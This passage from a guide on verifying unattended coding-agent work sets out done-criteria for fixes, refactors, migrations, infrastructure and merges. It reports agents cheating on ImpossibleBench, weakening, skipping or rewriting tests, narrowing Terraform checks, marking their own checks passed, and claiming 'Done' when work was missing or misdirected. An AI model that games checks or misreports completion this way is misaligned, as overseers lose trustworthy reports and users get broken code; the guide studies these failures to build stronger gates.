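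To keep the risk of a false pass below 5 percent over ten bad attempts, the gate would have to pass no more than about 0.5 percent of bad work.

These figures assume that every attempt is bad, but in practice the agent may fix the problem before a bad attempt passes the gate. Suppose each attempt has a 20 percent chance of being correct, and the gate always accepts correct work. Each attempt then has a 20 percent chance of ending the run with a real success and a 4 percent chance of ending it with a false one, so one in six "done" results is false. If the task is so hard that only 1 percent of attempts are correct, about five in six "done" results are false, even though the gate is just as accurate.

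Assuming that a check's errors are independent across attempts can make the risk of passing bad work look higher or lower than it is. A script normally gives the same result each time it checks the same work. If it cannot detect bad work on 5 percent of tasks but always catches it on the rest, the risk stays at 5 percent however many times the agent tries.

But an agent that learns from rejections can raise the risk above 40 percent. If the tax check names the first product with a wrong rate, the agent can correct just that product, or delete it, and try again. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33 to 38 percent. It also raised the success rate on ordinary tasks from 80 to 83 percent, so removing feedback could mean fewer of those tasks succeed. The experiment did not measure whether the gate became easier to fool with each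 attempt. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose measuring this but do not yet have enough data.

The work and the gate may also contain the same mistakes if the same model wrote both. A model that omits products sold abroad when it corrects the tax rates may also omit them from the check. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a related study in which two copies of one model handed work to each other. Both copies failed on 90 percent of the tasks on which either failed. The study compared two workers, not a worker and a gate, so it gives a reason for caution but doesn't estimate how often a gate will miss the agent's mistakes.

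An engineer can reduce the risk by withholding some checks until the end. *SWE-Marathon* does this on most tasks, with visible tests that agents can use freely and stricter hidden tests for the final score. The harness should not reveal which hidden case failed, since the agent could then fit its next attempt to that case. The log should include the number of attempts, because a pass on the tenth try is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

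### Finished work that fails the check

A gate's developer may not know that it rejects finished work. Before building their mutants, Bhardwaj and colleagues found six faulty gates by hand. The gates' developers had documented the weakness in three of the four that were too lenient, but in neither of the two that were too strict. One of the strict gates rejected commit messages containing an exclamation mark, which the relevant standard allows as a warning that a change may break other software. Six cases are too few to estimate a general rate, but a plausible explanation is that developers often know which bad cases a check will miss, but usually haven't thought of the valid cases it rejects.

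Widely used benchmarks have the same problem. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it would stop using a benchmark it had helped create. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. According to a summary by Useful Machines, 59.4 percent of them had serious faults in their tests or descriptions, and some of the tests rejected working solutions.

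That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because a model is more likely to fail problems with faulty tests. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16 percent, and the unaudited problems may contain more faulty tests. Zhang and colleagues compared verification designs on SWE-bench Verified, so some of the attempts they counted as failures may have been correct.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that tasks taken from real software projects were too strict, too vague or misleading. Some models had also copied the fix from the project's history, so the benchmark could reject a working answer and also accept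 one the model had looked up.

In an unattended run, a faulty test can lead to a false completion. If the test contradicts the task, the agent can pass only by doing the wrong thing. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues created this situation on purpose. When they let agents flag a faulty task for a person and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, with a relatively small loss of performance on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The harness should save the disputed test with its record of the stall, so that the engineer can decide in the morning whether the agent or the test was wrong.

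## Done states for each kind of change

Most of the logging contract applies to other jobs, but the `end_state` lines have to change with the kind of work. For example, a version number doesn't show whether a program got faster. The table gives a starting point for ten kinds of change.

| Change | Evidence the gate requires | What must stay unchanged | What no check settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | A test that reproduces the bug fails on the old code and passes on the new | Every test that passed before | Whether the bug has other forms |
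| Security fix | The attack works on the old version and fails on the new | Legitimate requests still succeed | Whether another route leads to the same weakness |
| Feature | Acceptance tests pass through the page, command or API that users meet | Existing features | Whether users wanted it |
| Refactoring | The requested structure is there, and old and new code give the same outputs | The tests and the behavior | Inputs nobody tried, and whether the code is easier to read |
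| Dependency upgrade | The package manager installs the new version and no older copy; build and tests pass | Behavior that the new version doesn't deliberately change | Whether a changed expectation is right |
| Migration across a codebase | The number of old calls falls from a known figure to zero | The features that made those calls | Calls the search cannot see |
| Performance | A named workload speeds up by more than the noise margin | The results of the computation | Whether real traffic resembles the workload |
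| Database schema and data | Every table has its constraints and indexes, and a reconciliation query finds no differences | Row counts and values | Whether the old data were right |
| Infrastructure | A fresh plan of the whole configuration finds nothing to change | The list of resources that should exist | Whether the configuration is what the shop needs |
| Documentation | The site builds, links work, and examples run | Addresses that other pages link to | Whether the text is true and clear |

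An agent could satisfy several entries in the second column by destroying something. It could stop an attack by switching off the page under attack, or bring the count of old calls to zero by deleting the features that made them. The third column is meant to rule that out.

### Bug fixes and the two test lists

The standard form for a bug fix comes from SWE-bench, the benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected merged pull requests that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. For each one they ran the new tests on the old code, added the developers' fix, and ran the tests again. Comparing the two logs produced two lists:

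- `FAIL_TO_PASS` contains the tests that failed without the fix and passed with it. They are the evidence that the bug is gone.
- `PASS_TO_PASS` contains the tests that passed both times. They are the evidence that the fix has broken nothing else they cover.

A patch solves the task only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. A test missing from the log counts as failed. The criterion excludes tests that fail both with and without the fix, so a project with some long-broken tests can still use the method. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

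SWE-bench takes both lists only from the test files that the developers' pull request changed. An overnight gate should run the whole suite, because a fix to the checkout code may break invoicing.

The reason for the first failure also matters. Jimenez and colleagues discarded tasks in which the old code produced errors about missing imports or attributes. *SWE-Factory* (2025), which builds similar benchmarks automatically, calls this pattern "error2pass", meaning that the test fails at first only because it cannot run. If an agent writes a test that refers to a file it hasn't created yet, the test will fail until the file exists and then pass, which is no evidence that the test can detect the bug.

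Even a valid test may cover only part of the problem. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of seaborn, a Python package for drawing charts, which mishandled missing values when fitting a curve to two columns of data. The test used only data with gaps in both columns, so it could not detect a patch that failed when only one column had a gap. The paper also cites an earlier finding that agents could pass without addressing the issue on 5.3 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 7.7 percent in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection. Because a patch that passes its tests may still be incorrect, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) calls it "plausible", a term from research on automatic program repair.

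### The Oslo bug from start to finish

Before going to bed, the engineer at the online shop turns the bug report into a test:

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("country, postcode", [("NO", "0150"), ("NO", "5003")])
def test_checkout_accepts_postcode(country, postcode):
    order = place_test_order(country=country, postcode=postcode)
    assert order.status == "accepted"
    assert order.address.postcode == postcode
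```

This runs once for Oslo and once for Bergen, whose postcodes have no leading zero. The last line rules out a fix that only stops the form from counting digits. With that fix, the shop would accept the order but print "150" on the parcel. The engineer also writes a case for Dresden, Germany, postcode 01067, and stores it where the agent cannot read it.

1. At 23:00 the harness runs the whole suite three times on the latest commit of the main branch. Oslo and Dresden fail each time, with the form's complaint about the length of the postcode, so they go on the fail-to-pass list. Bergen and 611 older tests pass each time and go on the pass-to-pass list. Two older tests pass only sometimes. They go on neither list, and the log names them.
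2. The harness makes the test files read-only and starts the agent.
3. The agent finds the line that turns the postcode into a number. It adds code that puts zeros back until the number has four digits, runs the visible tests and reports that it has fixed the bug.
4. On a separate machine, the harness fetches the 23:00 commit again and applies the agent's changes, leaving out any to the tests or their settings. It then copies in its own tests and runs them all. Oslo passes, but Dresden fails. Without its zero, 01067 becomes 1067, which already has four digits, so the agent's code adds nothing.
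5. The harness tells the agent only that a hidden test failed. The agent looks at the conversion again and decides to keep postcodes as text throughout.
6. The harness repeats step 4, and every test on both lists passes. The log records the two commits, the lists, the results and the fact that it took two attempts.

The code change is then done, although the job is not, because the engineer also wanted the fix merged and live.

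The agent had several ways to weaken the test instead of fixing the bug:

| What the agent might do | Why it doesn't work |
|---|---|
| Delete or rename the test | The gate looks for each test by name and counts a missing one as failed |
| Mark the test as skipped or expected to fail | Only the status "passed" counts |
| Change the expected postcode | The gate runs the harness's copy of the test |
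| Change `place_test_order` so that it always reports success | That helper is in the protected directory with the tests |
| Change the settings so that fewer tests run | The settings come from the harness, and the missing tests count as failed |
| Write code that recognizes "0150" | Dresden still fails |

The order in step 4 matters because a patch applied after the tests are in place, as in the original SWE-bench procedure, could in principle alter them. Copying the tests in last avoids this, provided that none of the agent's code can rewrite them during the run, as one agent's build script did in *SWE-Marathon*. These precautions are worthwhile because Luo and colleagues found decisive weakening or bypassing of tests in 71 of their 1,262 failed upgrade runs, a count that excludes any tampering in runs that passed.

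If the engineer has no time to write a test, an agent has to write it, and the test may then contain the same mistake as the fix. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) studies agents that write both. Each of its 433 tasks comes with the developers' own fix and test, so researchers can score the agent's fix and test separately. The shop has no developer fix or test to compare against overnight, but it can have one session write the test from the bug report, confirm that the test fails on the old code, and lock it before a different session starts on the fix.

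### Security fixes

A security fix is a bug fix whose reproducing test is an attack. Suppose a customer can read other people's invoices by changing the number in the web address. The test logs in as one customer and requests another's invoice. It must receive the invoice on the old version and be refused on the new one.

The attack also fails if the invoice page crashes for everybody, so the gate needs a second test in which the customer opens her own invoice. The gate should also require the specific refusal that the shop is meant to send, because a timeout could mean that the server is down. An agent could pass by blocking only the exact request in the report, so the engineer should keep a few variants hidden from it, such as the same request sent through the mobile app. Passing those tests still wouldn't prove that every route is closed.

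### Features

An agent can build a feature where users never reach it. Yang and colleagues describe a task to replace a text field with a dropdown for choosing a domain. The agent updated a form and the server code, passed a build and wrote "All changes are in place." But the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used text fields. In another session, an agent raised a service's default search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the serious findings. The page's search requests still specified 100, which overrode the new default.

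A test of the form, or of the service with its default settings, would have passed in these cases, so an acceptance test has to start where the user starts. For a discount code at the shop, it would open the checkout, enter the code, and require the total to fall by 10 percent. A second test would enter an expired code and require the total to stay the same.

Testing through the page also lets the engineer write the tests before the feature exists. Jimenez and colleagues excluded tests that call functions first introduced in the developers' fix, because nobody can guess what the developers will name a function. An acceptance test needs only the names that users see, and the engineer can put those in the request.

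### Refactoring

Refactoring changes the structure of code without changing what it does, so the existing tests should pass both before and after. An agent can achieve that by doing nothing. As *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the gate also needs a structural condition. *CodeTaste* (2026), a benchmark of refactorings from real projects, gives each patch one score based on whether the program still works and how closely the patch matches the change that human developers intended. An unattended run has no human patch to compare with, so the engineer has to replace a goal like "make the checkout code cleaner" with a structural condition that a script can test, such as "only one function in the shop parses postcodes".

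Passing unmodified tests is weak evidence that behavior is unchanged. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) had six models simplify or speed up small Python programs. They ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs and compared the outputs, a method called differential fuzzing. Of 3,538 rewrites, 933 gave a different output at least once, and the rates for individual models ranged from 19 to 35 percent. The existing tests missed 202 of the 933.

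An engineer who sees a passing test suite needs to know what share of passing rewrites changed behavior. If every rewrite in which fuzzing found no change also passed its tests, about 2,807 rewrites passed, and about 7 percent of those had changed behavior. The study used older models, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o, and each program had only a handful of tests, so today's rate at the shop could be lower. It could also be higher, because the models did worst on the longest programs. More tests did not obviously help, since suites with about 21 tests per program missed the same share of changed rewrites as suites with three.

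Differential tests suit an unattended refactoring because the old code supplies the expected outputs, including wrong ones that other programs may rely on. For the shop's checkout, the harness could replay last month's orders through both versions and compare totals, addresses and outgoing emails. Even if all of them match, the versions may differ on an order unlike any in the sample. Where replay is impractical, the engineer can plant defects in the code before the agent starts, as Bhardwaj and colleagues did with finished work, and check whether the tests catch them. For code, this is called mutation testing.

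### Upgrades and migrations

The logging contract already specifies a dependency upgrade, and the failures recorded by Luo and colleagues show why it checks versions as well as tests. The agent had made no effective upgrade in 154 of their 1,262 failed runs, including 70 of the 150 failures for one pairing of model and harness.

An upgrade can also break the rule that old tests must still pass. In 142 of the benchmark's 203 upgrades, the developers had changed existing expectations or test data to match the new library. For example, after the database ArcadeDB upgraded its query engine, adding one to the largest long integer started causing an overflow error. A test that expected the old result would have failed even though the upgrade was correct.

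The pass-to-pass list therefore needs an exception procedure. The agent can propose a changed expectation in a separate commit, with a link to the release note that announces the new behavior, and the run stops for the engineer to decide. Agents don't reliably look for such notes without prompting. The best pairing consulted documentation in only 18 of its 203 runs. When Luo and colleagues told agents to read the migration guide, update the whole repository and test the result, the two strongest pairings solved 15.0 and 6.1 percent more tasks. The gain may not come from reading the guide, since the instructions also covered the other two steps.

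A migration replaces an old way of doing something throughout the code, so the natural measure is the number of old uses left. In js-wacz, another project in the benchmark, a new version of a file-search library required `globSync` in place of `glob.sync`. A script can count the lines that still contain the old form:

```bash
git grep -n 'glob\.sync' | wc -l
```

This command should print zero, but it also prints zero if the search fails or runs in a folder with no such calls. The harness should first run the same command on the old commit and require the expected number, say 37. The search will also miss calls that use another name for the function. If the project owns the old function, the harness can delete it and build again. A compiler will find any remaining call, but in Python or JavaScript the missing function may not cause an error until the call runs in production.

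### Performance

*Accelerate Bench* (2026) defines a performance task by the computation that must be preserved and the workload that must become faster. Under this definition, "speed up the checkout" becomes "process these 5,000 recorded orders faster, with identical totals". The totals need hidden tests as well as visible ones, because *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) found that some large speed-ups came from shortcuts that exploited the benchmark. It concludes that raw speed-up is unsafe as a score.

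The harder problem is noise, because the same program takes a slightly different time on each run. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared three benchmarks' rules for deciding whether a speed-up is real. They then reran the benchmarks' reference patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine.

| Benchmark | What counts as a real speed-up | Faster in all 12 replays | Met the rule in all 12 |
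|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | Each selected test runs at least 1.2 times as fast | 91 of 102 | 39 of 102 |
| SWE-Perf | A gain above 5 percent that passes a statistical test | 48 of 140 | 11 of 140 |
| SWE-fficiency | The average gain exceeds twice the standard deviation of the new times | 470 of 498 | 411 of 498 |

(GSO accepts 1.1 times for some tasks with few tests.)

SWE-Perf did badly because its speed-ups were tiny, not because its timings were unusually noisy. The median change was 0.03 percent, while the timings for a typical task varied by 1.41 percentage points. Its workloads came from ordinary unit tests, which may barely run the code that the developers improved.

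The SWE-fficiency rule is simple enough for an overnight gate. Suppose the orders took 180 seconds on average with the old code, and the new times have a standard deviation of 5 seconds. A new average of 172 seconds fails, because the 8-second gain is less than twice the standard deviation. An average of 165 seconds passes. The harness should run on the type of machine that serves customers, and it should alternate old and new runs on the same machine so that a busy hour affects both.

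Agents may not supply measurements unless required to. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that agents' performance pull requests included validation much less often than people's, and that agents tended to justify changes by reasoning about the code, while people offered benchmarks. A later study, *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026), found that numerical measurements were sparse in both groups, so an agent that imitates people won't meet this standard either.

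### Databases

Yang and colleagues give the clearest example of a database check that covered too little. An agent was working on a migration that had to give tables the same indexes whether the program had newly created, rebuilt or recovered the tables. An index lets a database find rows without reading the whole table. Two tests that compared indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete."

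The migration code first checked each table's keys, the columns that identify its rows or link them to another table. If the primary or foreign key was already composite, meaning that it combined several columns, the code returned before the step that made sure the indexes existed. A table that had its composite key but had lost its indexes would never get them back. The tests did not include such a table, and someone found the early returns only later, by reading the source.

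Ordinary tests are unlikely to catch this kind of omission. A missing index usually slows queries without changing their results, so the shop would keep working until the table grew. The requirement covered three ways a table could arise. For each, the key might or might not already be composite, and the indexes might or might not be present, which makes twelve cases. A gate could build a small table for each case, run the migration, and read the resulting indexes from the database's catalogue. It should then list the indexes of every real table the same way.

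Moving data needs a comparison of the contents. Suppose the agent copies the shop's 48,000 orders to a new table that stores amounts in øre instead of kroner (100 øre make a krone). This reconciliation query counts the orders that don't match:

```sql
SELECT count(*)
FROM old_orders o
FULL OUTER JOIN new_orders n ON n.order_no = o.order_no
WHERE o.order_no IS NULL
   OR n.order_no IS NULL
   OR n.total_ore IS DISTINCT FROM o.total_kroner * 100;
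```

The query must return zero, but that alone doesn't show that the move succeeded. If the agent copied an order twice, both copies match the original and the query still returns zero. A uniqueness constraint on order numbers prevents this. The query also returns zero if both tables are empty, so the gate must compare the row count with the 48,000 recorded before the move. The row count isn't sufficient alone either, because one lost order and one duplicate leave it unchanged.

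The shop has to stop taking orders during the comparison, or the harness has to compare both tables as of the same moment. The old table must also stay until the check passes, so that the change is easier to reverse.

### Infrastructure

HashiCorp's Terraform sets up servers and networks from a written configuration. Its `plan` command compares the configuration with what exists and lists the changes needed to make them match. After the agent applies its changes, running `plan` again should therefore list no changes.

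HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes the option `-detailed-exitcode`, which lets a script read the result from the exit code. Code 0 means there is nothing to change, 1 means an error, and 2 means the plan worked and found changes. Without the option, a successful plan returns 0 whether or not it found changes, so a gate that omitted it would pass unfinished work.

As a Claude Code Stop hook, the bare command would let Claude stop on code 1, so expired credentials could end the run as finished. It needs a wrapper that turns every code except 0 into 2:

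```bash
terraform plan -detailed-exitcode -input=false >&2
if [ $? -eq 0 ]; then exit 0; else exit 2; fi
```

Other software can also mishandle the codes. *Terraform detailed-exitcode causes PLAN to fail, when exit code = 2*, a post on HashiCorp's forum, describes a pipeline running PowerShell that received 1 instead of 2. With a different command shell, the pipeline received 2 but treated it as a failure.

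An agent can also get a clean plan by narrowing what Terraform compares. With `-refresh=false`, Terraform ignores changes made outside it. With `-target`, it checks only selected resources and their dependencies, and HashiCorp warns that routine use can leave differences undetected. Settings can also be excluded from comparison in the configuration. The harness should therefore run the full command itself and stop for human review if the agent has added such an exclusion. It also needs a list of the resources that must exist, because if the agent removes a server from the configuration and applies the change, the server will be gone but the next plan will still be clean.

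The plan has to be fresh because a colleague may have changed something since the last one. A plan with no changes shows only that the live system matches the configuration, so it won't reveal a mistake in the configuration itself, such as sending customers to the test shop.

### Documentation

A program can build the documentation site, follow every link, and run each example to compare its output with the output on the page. This catches examples that stopped working when the code changed. The gate should also count the examples before and after the change, since an agent can pass the check by deleting a broken example.

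These automatic checks don't test the sentences between the examples. Of the 339 disputed claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 17 stated a wrong rule about how a tool or program behaves. In one, an agent said that a tool doesn't print its closing message in trial mode, and the user showed a trial run that included the message. On a documentation page, the agent's sentence would have passed every automatic check. A second model can compare the text with the code and find some contradictions, but a person who knows the software should read the page before customers rely on it. An unattended run should therefore count as finished when the draft passes the automatic checks and is ready for that person to review.

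### Spotify's verifiers

Spotify uses background agents to change code across thousands of software components. Its December 2025 post *Background Coding Agents* ranks three ways a run can fail. An agent that produces no pull request is a minor annoyance. A pull request that fails CI is worse, because an engineer has to decide whether the half-finished code is worth fixing. The most serious failure is a pull request that passes CI but is wrong, because reviewers are unlikely to notice the error among thousands of changes.

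The company addresses this with verifiers, small programs that run formatters, builds and tests. The repository's contents determine which verifiers activate. For example, a `pom.xml` file activates the one for Maven, a tool that builds Java projects. The agent sees only a general tool for checking its work, not the verifiers behind it. To save space in the agent's context, the verifiers return the most relevant error messages after a failure and a very short message after a success.

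The agent can call the tool at any time, but the harness also runs all the relevant verifiers before it opens a pull request. With Claude Code, a Stop hook runs them. If any verifier fails, the pull request doesn't open and the user gets an error message. Separate software pushes the code, and the agent works in a container with almost no access to other systems.

Spotify thus chooses its checks by the kind of code rather than the kind of change. A Maven project gets the same build and tests whether the agent is upgrading a library or refactoring. These checks cover much of the table's third column but little of the second. After they run, a model judges the task-specific part by comparing the agent's changes with the original prompt. Spotify added this judge because some agents did more than the prompt required, such as refactoring code or disabling unreliable tests. Across thousands of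 sessions, the judge rejected about a quarter, and the agent recovered in half of those, leaving about one session in eight with an unresolved rejection. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge, so nobody knows how many of the rejections were right or how many bad changes it let through.

Spotify's verifiers ran only on Linux machines with one type of processor, so they couldn't check iPhone apps. ZenML, which publishes summaries of how companies use language models, reports that integration tests also failed for lack of permissions, and that the team at first skipped some of these tests. Spotify then moved verification to its CI systems, which could already run builds and tests in every environment it needed.

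ZenML also reports that an additional verification step became unnecessary as models improved, but that Spotify had to strengthen its tests because some changes now merged without human review. This account is second-hand, so a team thinking of dropping a similar step should first measure what it still catches. The need for stronger tests is easier to accept, because a verifier that runs a component's tests can only be as good as those tests, and teams had less reason to improve them while people reviewed every change.

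## When a pull request counts as merged

The Oslo fix has passed every test on both lists, but it still exists only on the agent's branch, and the engineer also asked for a merge. On GitHub, which hosts the shop's code, the fix must go through several states before it is merged, and a program can test for each one.

| State | What proves it | What an agent might mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed | The intended branch on GitHub points to the tested commit | A successful push to some other branch |
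| Opened | `state` is `open`, and `head.repo`, `head.ref` and `head.sha` match the agent's repository, branch and commit | An open pull request that tracks something else |
| Checks passed | Every required check has the conclusion `success` on `head.sha` | A pass on an earlier commit, or a skipped check |
| Approved | An approving review whose `commit_id` equals `head.sha` | Approval of an earlier version |
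| Queued | A `merge_group` event with the action `checks_requested` | A merge command that returned no error |
| Merged | `merged_at` contains a date | `state` is `closed` |
| Main branch still passing | The required checks and the task's own tests pass on the latest commit of main | Passes from before the merge |

The `state` field in GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull requests* has only two values, `open` and `closed`. A pull request becomes `closed` when it merges, but also when a colleague rejects the fix and closes it. A loop that waits for `closed` would record that rejection as a success, so the harness should wait for a date in `merged_at`. It shouldn't rely on `merge_commit_sha`, which can hold the identifier of a trial merge while the pull request is still open.

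An agent can also run the merge command, `gh pr merge`, without merging anything. Some branches require a merge queue, which tests waiting pull requests together before merging them. On these branches, the command adds the pull request to the queue if the required checks have passed, and otherwise turns on auto-merge, which waits for all required checks and reviews (GitHub, *Merging a pull request with a merge queue*). The pull request may then never merge, because auto-merge turns off if someone without write permission pushes a new change (GitHub, *Automatically merging a pull request*).

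A harness that listens for events also cannot tell from a `merge_group` event's `destroyed` action alone whether a pull request merged. The queue sends this event when it discards a group of pull requests, and GitHub's *Today we are announcing the general availability of pull request merge queue* (2023) explains that this happens both when the group merges and when it becomes invalid.

### 225 tests and the wrong branch

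Yang and colleagues describe an agent that pushed its finished work to the wrong place. It merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done." The pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's fork, a separate copy of the repository, but the agent had pushed a new branch with a prefixed name to the main repository.

The user questioned the report because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent pushed to the branch name that the pull request expected, but the pull request didn't change. Eventually it found that it had been pushing to the main repository instead of the fork. It pushed the merge commit to the fork and confirmed that the pull request pointed to that commit and had no conflicts.

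A harness could have caught both misdirected pushes by comparing `head.sha`, the latest commit on the pull request, with the commit that passed the tests. The same comparison would have caught an error in another session, where the agent reported that a fix was "already on that PR" even though the pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix.

### Checks that did not run

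GitHub accepts required checks only on a pull request's latest commit, so a pass on an earlier commit doesn't allow a merge. A harness that queries check results itself must also specify the latest commit.

A required check can count as passed on GitHub even if it never ran. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* lists `success`, `skipped` and `neutral` as the successful results. But if GitHub skips a whole workflow, for example because the workflow runs only when certain files change, the required check stays pending and blocks the merge. If a condition skips one job inside a workflow, the job reports success and, according to GitHub's *Status checks*, doesn't block the merge even if the check is required.

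Suppose a repository requires only one check, a job called `ready` that runs after the job `tests`. If `tests` fails, GitHub skips `ready`, and the pull request may still be mergeable. GitHub recommends giving `ready` the condition `always()` so that it runs even when `tests` fails. `ready` must then read the result of `tests` and fail if `tests` failed.

GitHub lets anyone with write access set the state of any check, so an agent with that access can also mark its own check as passed. This makes the check self-attested unless the engineer uses a setting, described in GitHub's *About protected branches*, that accepts the result only from a chosen app. Administrators are exempt from the branch's rules by default, so an agent running with the engineer's administrator credentials could merge despite a failing check. The agent should therefore have its own account with fewer rights.

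The harness should apply a stricter rule than GitHub does. It should keep a list of the required checks, accept only `success` from the CI service, and count a missing check as a failure.

Approvals can also go out of date. By default, an approval still counts after the agent pushes changes the reviewer hasn't seen. A team can set GitHub to dismiss approvals when the changes differ from what the reviewer approved, or to require someone other than the last person who pushed to approve the latest push. GitHub recommends dismissal for teams worried about unapproved changes getting into an approved pull request.

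### Two changes that fail together

The agent's fix keeps postcodes as text. Suppose that, on the same evening, a colleague adds a delivery surcharge for northern Norway by testing whether the postcode is at least 8000. Her tests pass because postcodes are still numbers on her branch, and the agent's tests pass because its branch has no surcharge. The two changes touch different files, so Git can combine them without a conflict. But Python cannot compare text with a number in this way, so the combined code fails on every Norwegian order.

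GitHub's default setting for required checks, called strict, prevents this by requiring each branch to include the latest main branch before it can merge, so the second change has to be tested again. On a busy repository, an overnight agent may have to update its branch and rerun the tests each time somebody else merges. The loose setting drops the requirement, and GitHub warns that checks may then fail after the merge.

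A merge queue does the updating automatically. GitHub's *Managing a merge queue*, in the edition for its self-hosted product, describes a procedure that would handle the two changes like this:

1. The colleague's pull request joins the queue. GitHub creates a temporary branch containing the latest main branch and her change, and asks the CI service to test it.
2. The agent's pull request joins behind hers. GitHub creates another temporary branch, containing the main branch, her change and the agent's.
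3. The branch with only her change passes. The branch with both changes fails when the surcharge code compares text with a number.
4. GitHub merges her change, removes the agent's pull request from the queue and gives the reason on its timeline.
5. The harness finds that `merged_at` is still empty and passes the failure to the agent, which updates the surcharge code and joins the queue again.

If the colleague's change had failed by itself, GitHub would have removed it and rebuilt the agent's temporary branch without it. If both branches had passed, GitHub could have merged the combined branch, bringing in both changes at once.

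Before the first unattended night, the team should check the workflow triggers and the merge queue settings. A GitHub Actions workflow that runs a required check must list `merge_group` as a trigger in addition to `pull_request`. Otherwise the workflow will not run for the queue, GitHub never receives the required check's result, and the merge fails. If the setting "Only merge non-failing pull requests" is off, a pull request that failed its checks can still merge when the last one in its group passes. The combined changes work, but the main branch may stop working if somebody later removes the last change.

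On github.com, GitHub offers merge queues only for public repositories that belong to an organization and for private ones on its Enterprise Cloud plan. Other teams can use strict checks and let the harness update the branch and retest.

### When later merges undo earlier ones

On 23 April 2026, a fault in GitHub's merge queue put incorrect code on main branches. When a group of more than one pull request used squash merging, which combines a pull request's commits into one, later merges reversed changes from earlier ones. GitHub (2026) counted 2,092 affected pull requests in 658 repositories. GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026) gives the window as 16:05 to 20:43 UTC. It also includes merges by rebasing, which the later account excludes.

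No commits disappeared from Git, but GitHub could not safely repair every main branch automatically. A harness that checked the main branch for the agent's commit could have found it in the history, even though a later commit had undone its changes. Running the repository's tests might not have revealed the problem either. If a later merge reversed the whole Oslo pull request, it would have removed the new test along with the fix, and the remaining tests would all pass.

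The harness should therefore run its own copy of the Oslo test on the latest main branch:

```bash
pr=$(gh api repos/shop/checkout/pulls/812)
git fetch origin main
[ "$(jq -r .merged_at <<<"$pr")" != null ] &&
[ "$(jq -r .head.sha <<<"$pr")" = "$tested" ] &&
git merge-base --is-ancestor "$(jq -r .merge_commit_sha <<<"$pr")" origin/main &&
./task_tests.sh origin/main
```

The two bracketed lines require that the pull request has merged and that its last commit is the one the harness tested. The next line checks for the merge commit in the main branch's history. It uses the merge commit because squashing creates a new commit, so the agent's original commit never reaches the main branch. The last line runs the protected tests. The harness also needs the CI results for the same commit of main.

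### What maintainers would reject

A merge can also provide evidence that tests cannot, if a person reviews the change first. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often maintainers would disagree with the tests. METR paid four active maintainers of three open-source Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without knowing who or what had written each patch, the maintainers either accepted it or requested changes and explained why.

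The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR used this rate as a baseline for how much maintainers' decisions vary, and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. For example, METR would report a 34 percent acceptance rate as 50 percent.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated grader's pass rate, compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the agent patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for variation in their decisions.

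Some of the rejections were about style or the project's standards. In others, the patch had passed the grader but broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. Requiring a maintainer's approval to merge can therefore catch some false completions that a test suite accepts.

The adjusted figure is useful for comparing a model with people, but an engineer who makes an overnight run wait for approval gets the unadjusted decision. The maintainers' raw acceptance rates were about a third to a half of the grader's pass rates. A rejection doesn't prove the code is wrong, since the same maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had accepted.

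Unlike contributors in real review, the agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, which probably lowered their acceptance rate. The maintainers had no CI results of their own, but METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, so current agents may do better. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the code quality problems, and it does not claim to have found a limit on what agents can do.

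### Merges without a reviewer

A project that doesn't require a review can merge a change that no one has judged. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), a set of statistics on agents' public work on GitHub, examined 230 agent pull requests merged from 7 May to 5 June 2026. All came from repositories that belonged to an organization or had at least ten stars. No human reviewer appeared on 44.3 percent of them.

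The share of pull requests with a human reviewer ranged from 33.3 percent for Claude Code to 87.5 percent for Cursor, so the overall figure of 44.3 percent depends heavily on how many pull requests each agent contributed. Amplifying doesn't report those counts or explain how the 230 were chosen. It covers only public repositories and warns that some agents leave no public trace. The overall figure therefore can't serve as an estimate for agent pull requests outside this sample.

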